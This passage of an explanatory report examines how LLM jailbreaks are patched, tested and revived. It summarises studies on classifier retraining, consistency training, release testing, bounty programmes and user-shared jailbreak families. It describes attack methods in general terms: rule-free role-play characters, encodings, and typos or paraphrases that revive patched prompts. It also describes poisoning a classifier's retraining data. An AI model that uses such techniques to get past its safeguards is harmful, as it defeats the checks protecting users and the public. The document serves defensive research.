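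The researchers tried this with six jailbreak strategies against the chat models GPT-4o, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. They generated about 1,000 imitations of each strategy and used them to retrain Llama Guard 2, an open classifier with 8 billion parameters. With one observed example of each strategy, the average attack success rate fell by 99.6% on familiar variants and by 93.6% on unfamiliar ones.

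These percentages are reductions from the original success rate. If a strategy had worked half the time, a 99.6% reduction would leave a success rate of 0.2%, and a 93.6% reduction would leave 3.2%. The unfamiliar variants kept about 16 times as much of their original success rate as the familiar ones.

The definitions of the two kinds of variant largely explain this difference. A familiar variant used the same strategy to make a new forbidden request. An unfamiliar variant also changed the strategy, for example by using a different encoding or kind of writing task. The imitations covered many forbidden topics but stayed close to the observed style, so the classifier saw more examples like the familiar variants than like the unfamiliar ones. The bookshop could do the same by training its chatbot on 1,000 letters about different mysteries. It would probably learn to recognise the letter trick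 for a new mystery, but the detective's diary would be harder to recognise.

Peng and colleagues also tested a repair in which a language model wrote text patterns to match the known jailbreaks. With one example per strategy, these patterns cut the success of familiar attacks more than 15-fold. When the attacks changed form, the patterns lost much more of their effect than the retrained classifier did.

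PatchBench and Rapid Response define similar prompts differently. PatchBench keeps the forbidden request and changes its wording, while the familiar variants in Rapid Response keep the style and change the request. A patch could therefore do well on one test and badly on the other. To find out whether a jailbreak has been fixed, a developer needs both tests, as well as variants that make larger changes to how the request is disguised.

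Training the classifier on more imitations made it much better at blocking attacks. When the researchers trained it on repeated copies of the observed jailbreaks, attacks succeeded 12% of the time, averaged over familiar and unfamiliar variants. With the full set of imitations, the rate fell to about 1.3%. Using a stronger model to write the imitations also helped, though less consistently. New jailbreaks therefore keep appearing partly because patches are too narrow, and developers can reduce the problem by generating variants before attackers do.

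The retrained classifier refused only slightly more harmless queries than before, partly because Peng and colleagues set its threshold to preserve the original refusal rate. They measured refusals on WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT queries, after filtering out inappropriate ones. They also used WildChat queries in training, and acknowledge that the classifier may have adapted to that collection. They did not test look-alikes like those in PatchBench, so the retrained classifier may still refuse more harmless queries that resemble the repaired jailbreaks.

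Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) report in *Rapid Poison* that Anthropic's safeguards now include the method. They applied it to Llama Guard 4, a newer classifier with 12 billion parameters, and trained the classifier until it reached at least 90% accuracy on held-out examples of each of three jailbreak strategies. They also found that outsiders who can feed jailbreaks into the retraining process can corrupt the classifier, making it block chosen harmless requests or miss harmful ones.

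### How far a repair reaches

Classifiers can fail badly on harmful requests disguised in unfamiliar ways. In a small test in *AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025), an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard caught 72% of 100 plainly worded harmful requests. When the researchers disguised the same requests in three different ways, it caught 50%, 20% and 12%.

Refusal training can have the same limitation. In July 2026, Kim, Park and Choi reported in *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models* that safety tuning a model on some categories of prompt largely failed to protect it against others.

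Yet some repairs also work against attacks very different from their training examples. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) describes a defence that changes the strength of selected attention heads, the parts of a model that determine how much weight it gives to different words. The defence rejected 96.4% of attacks on average when its harmful training examples were all plainly worded requests, and 96.6% when it was trained on three families of attack. The results may be similar because different jailbreaks have a common effect inside the model, such as the loss of attention to the harmful request that Hu, Chen and Ho measured. These figures are averages, so the defence could still be weak against one family of attack.

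The version trained on plain requests also shows how much the choice of harmless prompts matters. It let through 98.5% of prompts in one harmless set but scored 10.3% on a separate measure of over-refusal. Someone who saw only the first figure would think the repair had almost no side effects.

Consistency training tries to extend a refusal the model already has by teaching it to answer a disguised request as it answers the plain one. The bookshop chatbot already declines to name the murderer, so the training teaches it to decline the letter too. In an earlier version, developers save the model's answers to plain requests, then train it to give the same answers to the disguised ones.

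Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, argue that fixed answers encourage a model to memorise the surface of its training examples. In their version, published in May 2026, the model writes a new answer to the disguised request at each step. A frozen copy of the original model sees only the plain request and scores every token of that answer. For each token y, the training uses this difference:

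δ = log P(y | disguised request, answer so far) − log P(y | plain request, answer so far)

The first probability comes from the model in training and the second from the frozen copy. Suppose the model gives the opening "My dear niece" a probability of 60% when a customer asks for the letter, and the copy gives it 0.1% when someone simply asks who the murderer is. Treating the opening as one token, δ is log(0.6/0.001), or about 6.4. Training lowers δ, so the model becomes less likely to start the letter.

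Han and colleagues trained three open models on 100 harmful requests and their disguised versions, then tested the models on 100 new requests disguised in the same general way. Before training, 32% to 38% of these jailbreaks succeeded, depending on the model. Afterwards, at most 1% succeeded on any model trained with the new method, and at most 4% on any model trained with the older one. The two methods worked almost equally well on this fixed set of prompts.

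They then trained a separate attacker against each model. Each attacker was a language model with 7 billion parameters that learned from how well its earlier prompts had worked. The attackers broke the undefended models on an average of 97% of new harmful requests, compared with 32 to 38% for the fixed jailbreaks.

The new method kept this attacker's success rate at 1% or less on the two Qwen models. With the older method, the rate was about 12% on the smaller model and 4% on the larger one. The paper's abstract gives a worse average for the older method than the results section does, so the exact size of the new method's advantage is uncertain.

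On the third model, gpt-oss-20b, the two methods blocked about the same share of attacks, but the older one caused much more over-refusal and reduced the model's accuracy to single digits on tests of science, mathematics and following instructions. The new method preserved much more of the model's ability. Like AlphaSteer's advantage over CAST, this suggests that some of the harm to ordinary use comes from the repair technique rather than the added safety.

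Consistency training works only if the model already refuses the plain request, because otherwise the frozen copy has no correct behaviour to pass on. The attacker was a small program with a fixed amount of training, so skilled people might find approaches it missed.

### Several repairs in one system

Developers patch the same product many times, so they also need to know whether a new repair undoes an old one. PatchBench doesn't test this, and Canesse and colleagues leave interference between repairs to future work. Peng and colleagues trained their classifier on all six strategies together, and Han and colleagues tested a single round of training against jailbreaks.

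Yang and colleagues came closer by updating one small classifier against ten types of attack in turn. It caught every test attack when they used all the available examples. But they tested each type only right after the update that covered it, so the experiment doesn't show whether the classifier still caught the first type after the tenth update. The test attacks were also all harmful, so a classifier could have scored 100% on the encoded ones by flagging all encoded text, even a harmless recipe.

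The best evidence on repeated repair comes from Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*. They studied a classifier with 1.7 billion parameters that Sangfor Technologies, a Shenzhen company, runs in front of its customers' AI systems. Once staff confirm a new type of failure, they supply at least 30 examples, and language models then write about 4,000 training prompts, half harmful and half harmless. If the failure involves a new way to disguise harmful requests, the harmless half includes ordinary requests in the same disguise, so that the classifier can't rely on the disguise alone.

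Ming and colleagues followed six repairs, three for new disguises and three for new kinds of harmful content. They scored the classifier with F1, which falls both when it misses harmful prompts and when it blocks harmless ones:

F1 = 2 × harmful prompts caught / (2 × harmful prompts caught + harmful prompts missed + harmless prompts blocked)

The table gives F1 multiplied by 100, with the repairs in the order in which they happened.

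| New threat | Just before its repair | Just after its repair | After all six repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting in classical Chinese | 72.7 | 96.7 | 96.2 |
| Misinformation about territory | 24.6 | 99.0 | 99.1 |
| Misinformation about physical harm | 70.0 | 99.2 | 99.2 |
| Help with gambling | 60.0 | 98.6 | 98.2 |
| Role-play | 87.3 | 98.4 | 97.9 |
| Mathematical notation | 68.7 | 97.0 | 97.0 |

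The earlier repairs held as new ones were added. The classifier's score on classical Chinese was only 0.4 points lower after five more repairs, and its scores on six general safety tests stayed broadly stable. But the earlier repairs gave limited protection against the next threat, which is close to the whack-a-mole pattern. After five rounds of repair for other threats, the classifier's score on prompts disguised in mathematical notation had risen only from 58.0 to 68.7. A sixth round, aimed at that disguise, raised it to 97.0.

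For each version, Sangfor retrained the classifier from the same starting model on all the examples it had kept, rather than adding a patch to the previous version. It released a version only if no score on an earlier threat had fallen by more than five points. These rules help explain the stability, and a developer who adds quick patches without them might get a different result. Retraining a classifier this small is also much cheaper than retraining a large chatbot.

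The repair for role-play shows that over-refusal can fall while protection improves slightly. The original classifier caught 97.4% of harmful role-play prompts but also blocked 66.9% of harmless ones. After the repair, it caught 97.7% of the harmful prompts and blocked only 1.7% of the harmless ones. The original classifier had treated role-play itself as a sign of danger, and the harmless training examples taught it to distinguish harmless role-play from harmful role-play.

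Several authors work for Sangfor or did the research as interns there. They chose the six threats as representative of 15 that appeared between April and June 2026. The system closed 14 of the 15 without staff taking over, usually in about 16 hours. It failed twice on the remaining threat, an attack in a language with little training data, because the models that write the training examples are weak in such languages.

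Most of the test prompts for these six threats came from real customer traffic, which makes them more realistic than the generated variants in PatchBench, but they were still fixed sets. The final classifier did slightly worse on prompts reproduced from published attacks, scoring 92.4 on one set that used logical and mathematical notation.

These designs work well for comparing repairs because every repair is tested on the same prompts. They can also reveal a bad patch with little effort, since a model that fails on paraphrases or refuses harmless look-alikes has an obvious problem. A good score is harder to interpret. Apart from Llama-4-Scout, the models and classifiers repaired in the PatchBench, Rapid Response and consistency training experiments had between 3 and 20 billion parameters, while commercial systems combine larger models with several other guardrails. None of these experiments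 tested the repaired system against determined people who studied it, learned from its refusals and spent weeks looking for another jailbreak.

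## What testing before release can and cannot rule out

Before releasing a system, developers test it with large sets of prompts and pay people to try to break it. Suppose one such test finds no failures. If each prompt has the same chance p of getting a forbidden answer, and the results are independent, then the chance of a clean test with n prompts is (1 − p)^n. A clean test is good evidence against any failure rate that would have made it unlikely. With the usual cut-off of 5%, the highest rate still compatible with the test solves this equation:

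(1 − p)^n = 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

After 300,000 tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 1 in 100,000. If a service answers a billion prompts a day, that bound allows up to 10,000 forbidden answers a day. The true number could be far lower, or zero, but 300,000 tests are too few to show it. To bring the bound down to one failure a day, the developer would need 3 billion tests without a failure, as many prompts as the service answers in three days.

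Even 300,000 tests may rule out less than their number suggests, because a developer can produce that many prompts by putting 300 forbidden requests into each of 1,000 jailbreak templates. If a template tends to work for most requests or for none, the developer has tested something closer to 1,000 independent cases, and the bound on the share of working templates is 3 in 1,000. The bound also assumes that the automatic grader catches every failure. If it catches only half, the bound doubles.

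### When users differ from testers

The 3/n bound applies only to prompts that resemble the test prompts and arrive in the same proportions. Suppose the bookshop's owner tests the chatbot on 300,000 questions drawn at random from past customers' requests, and no ending leaks. If asking for the detective's diary always reveals the ending, but only one customer request in 10 million asks for it, the test had about a 3% chance of including such a request.

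The bound is correct at first, because the real failure rate of 1 in 10 million is below 1 in 100,000. Then a customer posts the diary request online, and others copy it until it makes up 1 in 1,000 requests. The failure rate is now 100 times the bound, although nobody has changed the chatbot. A test before release can sample only requests that people have already made or that testers thought of.

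Deliberate attackers are a harder problem because they search for prompts that get past the guardrail, while testing a random sample of prompts only estimates the average failure rate. If a handful of prompts among trillions get through, that rate is almost zero, but someone with a good search method may still find one quickly.

Developers can make tests more representative of ordinary use by basing them on real conversations. For OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the company took recent conversations with an older model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, removed identifying details and had GPT-5.5 write a new final reply to each. An automatic labeller then checked the new replies for forbidden content. OpenAI estimated, for example, that about 0.056% of GPT-5.5's turns, or one in 1,800, would potentially break its harassment policy if no other guardrail blocked them.

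OpenAI calls this method experimental. What users ask changes over time, and the company can't fully reconstruct the setting of each conversation. When OpenAI had GPT-5.4 Thinking rewrite its own replies, the failure rates sometimes differed from those in real use. In earlier research, the method could still predict whether a new model would have a very large increase in a given kind of failure. But the conversations come from users of the older model, so they can't include jailbreaks designed later for the new one.

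To measure resistance to attackers, OpenAI uses a separate test based on red-teaming exercises, in which attackers can probe, adapt and escalate over a whole conversation. It reports the model's worst-case performance on this test rather than an expected rate in real use.

### Forecasts from near misses

An ordinary test records only whether each prompt got a forbidden answer, so a prompt that nearly worked counts as a pass, just like one that had no chance of working. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) used how close each prompt came to working in a small test to predict failures in a large deployment, even if the test itself had no failures.

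They relied on the randomness in a model's answers. A prompt that the model almost always refuses may still get a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts. The researchers call this chance the prompt's elicitation probability. They found that the highest elicitation probability in a set of prompts tends to rise in a regular way as the set grows. If Q(n) is the level that only one prompt in n reaches, then approximately

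−log Q(n) = C × n^(−d)

where C and d are positive numbers that the researchers estimate from the ten most dangerous prompts in the test. Each time the number of prompts grows tenfold, −log Q(n) shrinks by the same factor.

Suppose that one prompt in 100 has at least a one-in-a-million chance of working, and one in 1,000 has at least a one-in-10,000 chance. In base 10, −log Q(n) falls from 6 to 4, so each tenfold increase in n multiplies it by two thirds. The formula gives the forecasts in the last three rows.

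| Number of prompts | Chance that the most dangerous one works on a single attempt |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% |

A developer who sent each of the first 1,000 prompts once would almost certainly see no failures. But among a million prompts, the most effective one would work about once in 15 attempts, and an attacker who found it could repeat it until it worked.

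Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, tested the method on requests for instructions to make ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. A version of Claude without refusal training wrote 100,000 prompts for each. The researchers fitted the formula to samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts and predicted the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. Overall, 72% of the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value. The share rose to 86% when they used 900 prompts to forecast for 90,000.

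Some forecasts missed by far more than a factor of ten. The average error was 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the prompts did worse, with an average error of 2.4, or a factor of about 250. Underestimating the danger is the more dangerous mistake for a developer deciding whether to release a model, and the simpler method did so 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method.

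Most of these forecasts concerned the probability of one particular harmful sentence, because the researchers could calculate that probability without generating any answers. A real attacker would accept any useful wording. In a smaller and more realistic experiment, the researchers sampled 100 or 500 answers to each prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a revealing keyword. Their forecasts of whether any prompt would work more than half the time were right in 75% of cases.

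Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of at least one harmful answer when users send each prompt once. This chance grows with the number of prompts, just as it grows with an attacker's repeated tries, so it can be high even if each prompt rarely produces a harmful answer. If each of 100,000 prompts has a 1 in 50,000 chance of producing one, the chance of at least one is about 86%. A developer who looks only for prompts that reliably produce harmful answers would miss this risk.

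The forecasts have the same main weakness as the 3/n bound, because Jones and colleagues assumed that test prompts and later prompts come from the same source and that attackers don't adapt to the model. They also extrapolated over at most three orders of magnitude, while going from 1,000 test prompts to a billion real ones takes six. They expect the trend to continue that far, but checking would have required millions or billions of prompts.

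Testers can instead search for failures on purpose, as an attacker would. Jones and colleagues point out that this may turn up failures too rare ever to occur in use, and may miss others because the testers looked in the wrong place. Their forecasts can help direct the search. When the choice was between a cheaper model that wrote many attack prompts and a more expensive one that wrote fewer, better prompts, the forecasts were right about which to use 63% of the time, and 79% of the time when the choice made a difference of more than a factor of 100.

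### Two public tests of one kind of guardrail

Anthropic has twice invited outsiders to search for jailbreaks that get past its Constitutional Classifiers. It trains these classifiers on examples that a language model writes from a list of allowed and forbidden kinds of content.

The first test was a *bug bounty*, a programme that pays outsiders for reporting failures. Anthropic gave participants ten forbidden questions and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, which in this test meant a single method that got detailed answers to all ten. Over two months, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking a prototype, and none of them found a universal jailbreak.

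The second test was a public demonstration in February 2025, with eight questions about chemical weapons. Over a week, 339 participants held more than 300,000 conversations with the system, which Anthropic estimates took about 3,700 hours. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days. Four participants did so on the sixth and seventh days, and Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak. A second participant's method was borderline, partly because the participant had to supply parts of the answer to the last question. The other two got detailed answers to every question, but their methods did not meet the contest's definition of universal. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

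The two results differ too little to show that the larger crowd did better than the smaller one. The number of hours rose by only about a quarter. If each hour is treated as an independent trial, which is a rough approximation, finding no universal jailbreak in 3,000 hours gives an upper bound of one per 1,000 hours by the rule of three. The demonstration produced one in about 3,700 hours, well within that bound. If this was the true rate in both tests, the first had a 44% chance of producing none.

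The two tests also differed in ways that probably made the demonstration easier:

- The over-refusal of the prototype in the first test may have blocked some jailbreaks as well.
- The demonstration had eight questions instead of ten, all on one subject.
- An automatic grader told participants in the demonstration whether an answer was detailed enough. Real attackers would have to follow the instructions to find out.

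Anthropic also added prizes of $10,000 and $20,000 on the third day of the demonstration, which may have attracted more effort. It left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in a live service it could have updated them or investigated users who repeatedly triggered them. The comparison therefore can't isolate the effect of having more people.

The timing within the demonstration is better evidence that a longer search matters, because the system and the questions stayed the same throughout. Four people got through the system soon after the fifth day. If Anthropic had ended the test on that day, it would have had a second test in which nobody got through.

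Neither test was designed to rule out narrow jailbreaks. In the demonstration, 339 participants got past the first question and four got past the eighth. Anthropic ran 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts against an updated version of the classifiers. The classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%, so about 440 prompts still worked. A system can therefore block almost every attempt to find a universal jailbreak and still give many people an answer to a single forbidden question.

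The grader was another source of error. It declined to grade about 1% of submissions, and 10% of those for the fourth question. Anthropic estimated that rerunning the grader would have changed the outcome of 0.26% of all submissions. Most affected participants resubmitted their answers, so the problem probably had little effect on the result.

### How long experts need

Testers can't show that a system has no jailbreaks, but they can measure how hard one is to find. AISI records how long its experts take to develop a universal jailbreak. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a member of AISI, compares these times in three ways.

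| What differs | Quicker to jailbreak | Slower to jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Release date (six months apart) | 10 minutes | over 7 hours |
| Subject of the requests, same model | 10 minutes (other harmful subjects) | about 5 hours (biological misuse) |
| Developer, recent models | about 30 minutes | about 5 hours |

The first row shows the fortyfold increase that AISI reported in December 2025. Its experts needed only to find and apply a public jailbreak for the earlier system, but they had to invent a new one for the later system. AISI expects a novice would have needed far longer.

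This is evidence that defences have improved, but not that the whole industry improved fortyfold in six months. The fortyfold increase is between two systems, and the third row shows that recent models from different developers can differ tenfold, so part of the increase may reflect which two systems AISI compared. Both systems in the first row were tested on biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended subjects. AISI saw much less progress for many other kinds of request.

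The improvement seems to come mainly from developers' work on guardrails, such as extra classifiers and training. AISI and the security company Gray Swan ran a public competition to attack AI systems, and compared the results with each model's capability, as measured by a difficult science test. Capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in how well the models resisted attack.

Davies calls time to jailbreak a "pretty rough metric". The result depends on who is attacking, and AISI's experts have developed more sophisticated attacks over the years. If a new model takes them as long to break as an old one did, it may be considerably stronger. Their hours are also hard to compare with other people's. They needed about seven hours to find a universal jailbreak for one well-defended system, while the participants in Anthropic's demonstration spent about 3,700 hours and found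 one. The systems and definitions of success were different, but a few skilled testers may well be more effective than a large crowd.

More recent figures are consistent with the trend but do not extend it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 reports that AISI's testers needed a few hours to get single answers on cyberattacks and about two more days to get parts of longer tasks, but AISI warned against comparing these times with those from its other tests. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* shows that defences were still uneven in July 2026. Besides Grok 4.5, FAR.AI broke Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300, a small fraction of what it estimated breaking Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol would cost.

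### Old tests on a new model

Testing takes a lot of effort, so developers want to reuse the results. A jailbreak found on last year's model can be used to test this year's, as OpenAI does in its regression tests. Whether such tests are enough depends on how much the two models' weaknesses overlap.

Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, using models that differed as little as possible. A number called a seed controls the random choices in both pretraining, where a model learns to predict text, and the later refusal training. In pretraining, the seed sets the initial values of the model's parameters and the order in which the model sees the data.

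The researchers used three models for each of 25 collections of pretraining data. Other researchers had pretrained the three with different seeds. Each of these 75 models was given the same safety training twice, with only the order of the examples changed, to produce 150 finished models. Each finished model answered 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times, and a classifier judged whether each answer was a refusal.

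The researchers then compared the models in pairs to see whether the same prompts got past both. A correlation of 1 means the two models' rates of failing to refuse rise and fall together perfectly across prompts, and 0 means they are unrelated. The table gives the results, corrected for the randomness of the answers.

| Comparison | Same pretraining run | Different runs, same data | Different data |
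|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of weaknesses | 0.984 | 0.811 | 0.779 |
| A prompt that works at least 90% of the time on one model also does so on the other | 75.0% | 60.9% | 58.7% |
| A template that leads another by 10 to 20 points on one model trails it on the other | 2.2% | 25.3% | 26.6% |
| The best of 91 templates on one model is also the best on the other | 67% | 27% | – |

Two models from the same pretraining run had almost identical weaknesses. A new run on the same data changed the weaknesses noticeably, and changing the data as well made only a little further difference. The most effective attack template was usually different after a new run. The weaknesses were so distinctive that Chang and colleagues could use a model's responses to just 50 random prompts to pick out the other model from its run, among all 75 runs, 98% of the time.

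Models pretrained with the same recipe and seed can still have different weaknesses. Chang and colleagues repeated one pretraining run twice with its original seed, on their own hardware. Tiny differences in how graphics chips calculate were enough to produce models whose weaknesses correlated at only 0.844 on average. To keep the same weaknesses, a developer would apparently have to build on the same pretrained model, since even repeating its recipe exactly produces a different one.

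If a developer has given an existing pretrained model another round of safety training, the old test results are probably a good guide to where it is weak. They may be less reliable than the correlation of 0.984 suggests, because the twins in this experiment were trained on the same safety examples in a different order, while a real update usually adds new ones. If the developer has pretrained a new model, it needs to search for weaknesses again.

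Old jailbreaks remain useful for testing a retrained model. Chang and colleagues took the 10% of prompts that worked best on one model and tried them on a second model trained separately on the same data. The second model failed to refuse them 93% as often as the first did. A developer who retries the strongest known jailbreaks will therefore find many of the new model's weaknesses.

Regression tests usually contain jailbreaks that once worked, but the greater danger is that prompts the old model refused may get past the new one. A developer who keeps only the successful jailbreaks loses some of the tests that the new model would fail. Saving the failed attempts and running them again would take little effort, though it can't replace a new search for jailbreaks. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI supplemented its regression tests with new rounds of red-teaming by its latest automated attackers.

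The same problem affects comparisons between models. Chang and colleagues found that pretraining data affected how often a model failed more than which prompts it failed on. But when they ranked two datasets by comparing one model trained on each, the order was the reverse of the one given by the averages of all six models per dataset 23.4% of the time. A difference of a few points between two models' attack success rates may therefore come from chance in training rather than a better method.

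These results have several limits. The classifier that scored the answers often mistook refusals for compliance. It estimated that models failed to refuse about 53% of the time on average, but a check against human labels lowered this to about 28%. When two of the researchers labelled 1,200 answers from four models, models from the same run still resembled each other more than models from different runs did. The experiment also measured whether models refused, not whether their answers would have helped an attacker. And it tested models on their own, while a commercial system may keep the same safety classifiers when its main model changes, so a jailbreak that beats those classifiers might carry over better.

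The most important limit is that the largest models had 1 billion parameters, far fewer than commercial chatbots. Chang and colleagues found the same pattern at 150 million and 300 million parameters, where the gap between models from the same run and models from different runs was slightly wider than at 1 billion. Three small sizes are too few to show whether the gap keeps shrinking as models grow. Testing this at commercial scale would mean pretraining the same large model several times. In an earlier study, a single run of a 7-billion-parameter model took about 15,000 hours of computing on an A100 chip, so few organisations other than the developers could afford the experiment.

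## Records of how users find, share and revive jailbreaks

Users can keep searching for jailbreaks indefinitely after a developer finishes testing a model for release, and many post what they find. Researchers have collected these posts and, less often, records of people's conversations with chatbots. Journalists and security companies have also retested some jailbreaks after a patch. These records cover people whom developers didn't recruit to test their models, but they leave out most failed attempts.

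### Jailbreaks that people posted in 2023

For *Do Anything Now* (2023), Shen, Chen and colleagues gathered 15,140 prompts shared between December 2022 and December 2023. They drew on 14 sources: three Reddit forums, six servers on the chat platform Discord, three websites for exchanging prompts and two existing datasets. They classed 1,405 of the prompts as jailbreaks, mostly because users had labelled them that way. The collection dates from ChatGPT's first year, but it follows jailbreaks through several updates of the same product.

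At least 803 accounts shared a jailbreak, and 79% of them did so only once. Shen and colleagues infer that most of these users were amateurs. Only 28 accounts kept refining and sharing jailbreaks for more than 100 days. The most active account posted 36 of them over 250 days and quickly adapted GPT-3.5 prompts for GPT-4 and Google's Bard.

To trace how the prompts changed, the researchers counted the single-character edits needed to turn each prompt into every other one. They linked pairs that were similar enough and used an algorithm to divide the resulting network into 131 families. About nine in ten families contained fewer than nine prompts. On average, two accounts shared the prompts in one of these small families over 42 days. The larger families averaged 24 accounts and 208 days.

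In the earliest and most widespread family of jailbreak prompts, users asked ChatGPT to play a character that didn't have to follow its rules. The first example appeared on Reddit on January 8, 2023, and variants reached other forums and Discord about a month later. A second family, which appeared in February, combined role-play with several other techniques. Its prompts averaged 934 tokens, compared with 426 in the first family. New posts in the first family stopped after October, possibly because OpenAI kept patching ChatGPT.

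Jailbreaks in general grew longer over the year, and their length peaked in June, September and November, when OpenAI released updated models. This suggests users were adding text to get past the new guardrails. The extra text may not have helped much. The researchers found only a weak link between prompt length and success, and it could have been due to chance.

Many of the jailbreaks also resembled harmless prompts for role-playing games, so a developer who blocks everything similar to the jailbreaks will block some games too, as Sangfor's original classifier did.

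### What happened when OpenAI patched them

Shen and colleagues then tested five prompts from each of the 11 largest jailbreak families, combining each prompt with 390 questions on 13 subjects that OpenAI's rules restricted. They sent each combination to each model five times, for a total of 107,250 requests per model.

The March version of GPT-3.5 answered 5.3% of questions about illegal activity without a jailbreak and an average of 51.7% with one. The best jailbreak prompt worked every time. The averages over all 13 subjects are harder to interpret because they include subjects on which the model rarely refused even without a jailbreak, such as political lobbying, where it answered 96.7% of plain questions.

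Five of the prompts succeeded more than 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The earliest of these had been publicly available online for over 240 days, but it may not have worked throughout that time, since the researchers tested fixed snapshots of the models.

They repeated the experiment on two later versions of GPT-3.5 and added 129 prompts from the smaller families. The table gives the percentage of questions that each version answered.

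| Version (2023) | No jailbreak | Large families, average | Large families, best prompt | Small families, average | Small families, best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 41.0 | 68.5 | 99.8 | 64.4 | 100 |
| June | 41.3 | 67.1 | 99.7 | 61.4 | 100 |
| November | 41.6 | 10.3 | 47.7 | 16.2 | 86.7 |

The June update made almost no difference to these prompts, even though they had been public for months. The November update stopped most of them. Of the 55 prompts from large families, 39 worked less than 10% of the time afterward.

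The November version was also much less likely to answer a question with a jailbreak attached than the same question on its own. It even refused to add one and one when a blocked jailbreak was attached. Shen and colleagues concluded that OpenAI had probably added a guardrail without announcing it. The guardrail seems to have reacted to the jailbreak's text rather than to the question.

A guardrail that recognises a prompt's text may miss it after small changes. The researchers tested this by paraphrasing the 55 prompts automatically, translating them into Chinese and back, or adding random spelling mistakes. With mistakes in 5% of the words, the average success rate rose from 10.3% to 38.8%, and the best prompt's rate rose from 47.7% to 77.8%. Paraphrasing and translation had similar effects. On average, an attacker needed fewer than ten rewritten versions to do better than the original prompt.

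The patch still had some value. Even with the rewritten prompts, the average success rate was only a little over half of what it had been in March, and slightly below the rate for questions asked without a jailbreak. Rewriting was more useful to someone who already had one of the best prompts. But the researchers used simple automatic methods, and a person who saw the refusals could have chosen the changes more carefully.

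Less popular jailbreaks sometimes worked just as well. In March, the most widely shared families had only a slightly higher average success rate than the small ones, so their popularity may have depended partly on who shared them. After the November patch, three prompts from small families, two from Discord and one from a prompt-sharing website, still worked more than 80% of the time. A developer who patches only the best-known jailbreaks could miss prompts like these.

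Jailbreaks written for one product also worked on others. The most effective prompts succeeded 91% of the time on Google's PaLM 2 and 97.3% on ChatGLM, although most of the collected prompts were written for ChatGPT. Separate filters gave limited protection. OpenAI's moderation classifier, which checked the answers, lowered the average success rate on GPT-3.5 by 9.1 percentage points, and two other companies' filters lowered it by three points or less.

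These guardrails are three years old and current ones are much stronger, so the success rates are weak evidence about a model like Claude Fable 5 or GPT-6 Astra. The way the November patch failed is more relevant, because later experiments comparing familiar and unfamiliar variants of a repaired jailbreak showed the same pattern.

### From posts to conversations

A collection of posts contains only what people thought worth sharing. Conversation logs can also show failed prompts, prompts that somebody used once and forgot, and the changes a user made after each refusal.

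*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) draws on such conversations to extract jailbreak tactics, which are general techniques rather than complete prompts. The researchers identified some tactics by hand and used GPT-4 to find more. They built a dataset, WildJailbreak, with one part for safety training and another for evaluation, and tested how the training affected models. Developers can use the extracted tactics to train models against combinations that no user has posted yet.

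For *Don't Listen To Me* (2024), researchers recruited 92 people with varied expertise and studied how they created jailbreak prompts. They then used what they learned to build a prototype that generates such prompts automatically.

Developers have records of far more conversations than outside researchers do, and some, such as Sangfor, now use them to test patches. The users in these records don't know they are taking part in a test, so they are less likely to behave like testers.

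### What users add to testing

The most obvious differences are the number of people and the time they have. The 803 accounts that Shen and colleagues found, in only 14 sources, outnumber the active participants in Anthropic's two public tests combined. The number of people may not matter much by itself, since a few experts can do better than a crowd. But the larger families of jailbreaks circulated for almost seven months on average, much longer than either test lasted, so people had time to adapt the same idea to several versions of a model.

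Users also want things that testers may not have thought to request. A bug bounty like Anthropic's pays for answers to questions the developer chose, so participants have little reason to look for other failures. *Tech users exploit Google, OpenAI AI to create bikini deepfakes* (Mwende, 2025) reported that in December 2025 *Wired* found people exchanging ways to make Google's and OpenAI's tools turn photographs of clothed women into bikini pictures. They often made and shared the pictures without the women's consent. A contest about chemical weapons would not have found this failure, however many people entered.

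Users make some discoveries by accident. In 2026 a user on X noticed that a particular image-editing request made ChatGPT produce strange pictures when there was nothing to edit. Android Authority reports that people replying to the post tried the request and shared their own results, many of them frightening. The users had found odd behaviour rather than a clear breach of the rules, and a tester looking for forbidden images might have recorded the original request as harmless.

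Sharing makes an accident like this more useful to attackers, because one person can notice the odd behaviour and another can turn it into a jailbreak. In the bookshop, a customer who has learned nothing about the ending might post that the chatbot becomes unusually talkative when it writes as the detective. Another customer reads the post, asks for a letter and gets the murderer's name. Shen and colleagues found a similar process in the comments under posted jailbreaks, where people often discussed how well each one worked.

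A patch can give these users more information. If the chatbot refuses a request that worked the day before, everyone who saved the old wording knows what the developer changed and can use that to look for a new wording.

### ChatGPT's images, January to July 2026

Image generators have guardrails like those for text. OpenAI's documentation describes classifiers that check a request before ChatGPT makes an image and another model that checks the result before the user sees it, according to Malwarebytes' *ChatGPT produced graphic violent images that shocked researchers* (2026). Mindgard, a British company that tests AI systems for weaknesses, says it got past these guardrails twice in 2026 and revived each jailbreak after it was patched.

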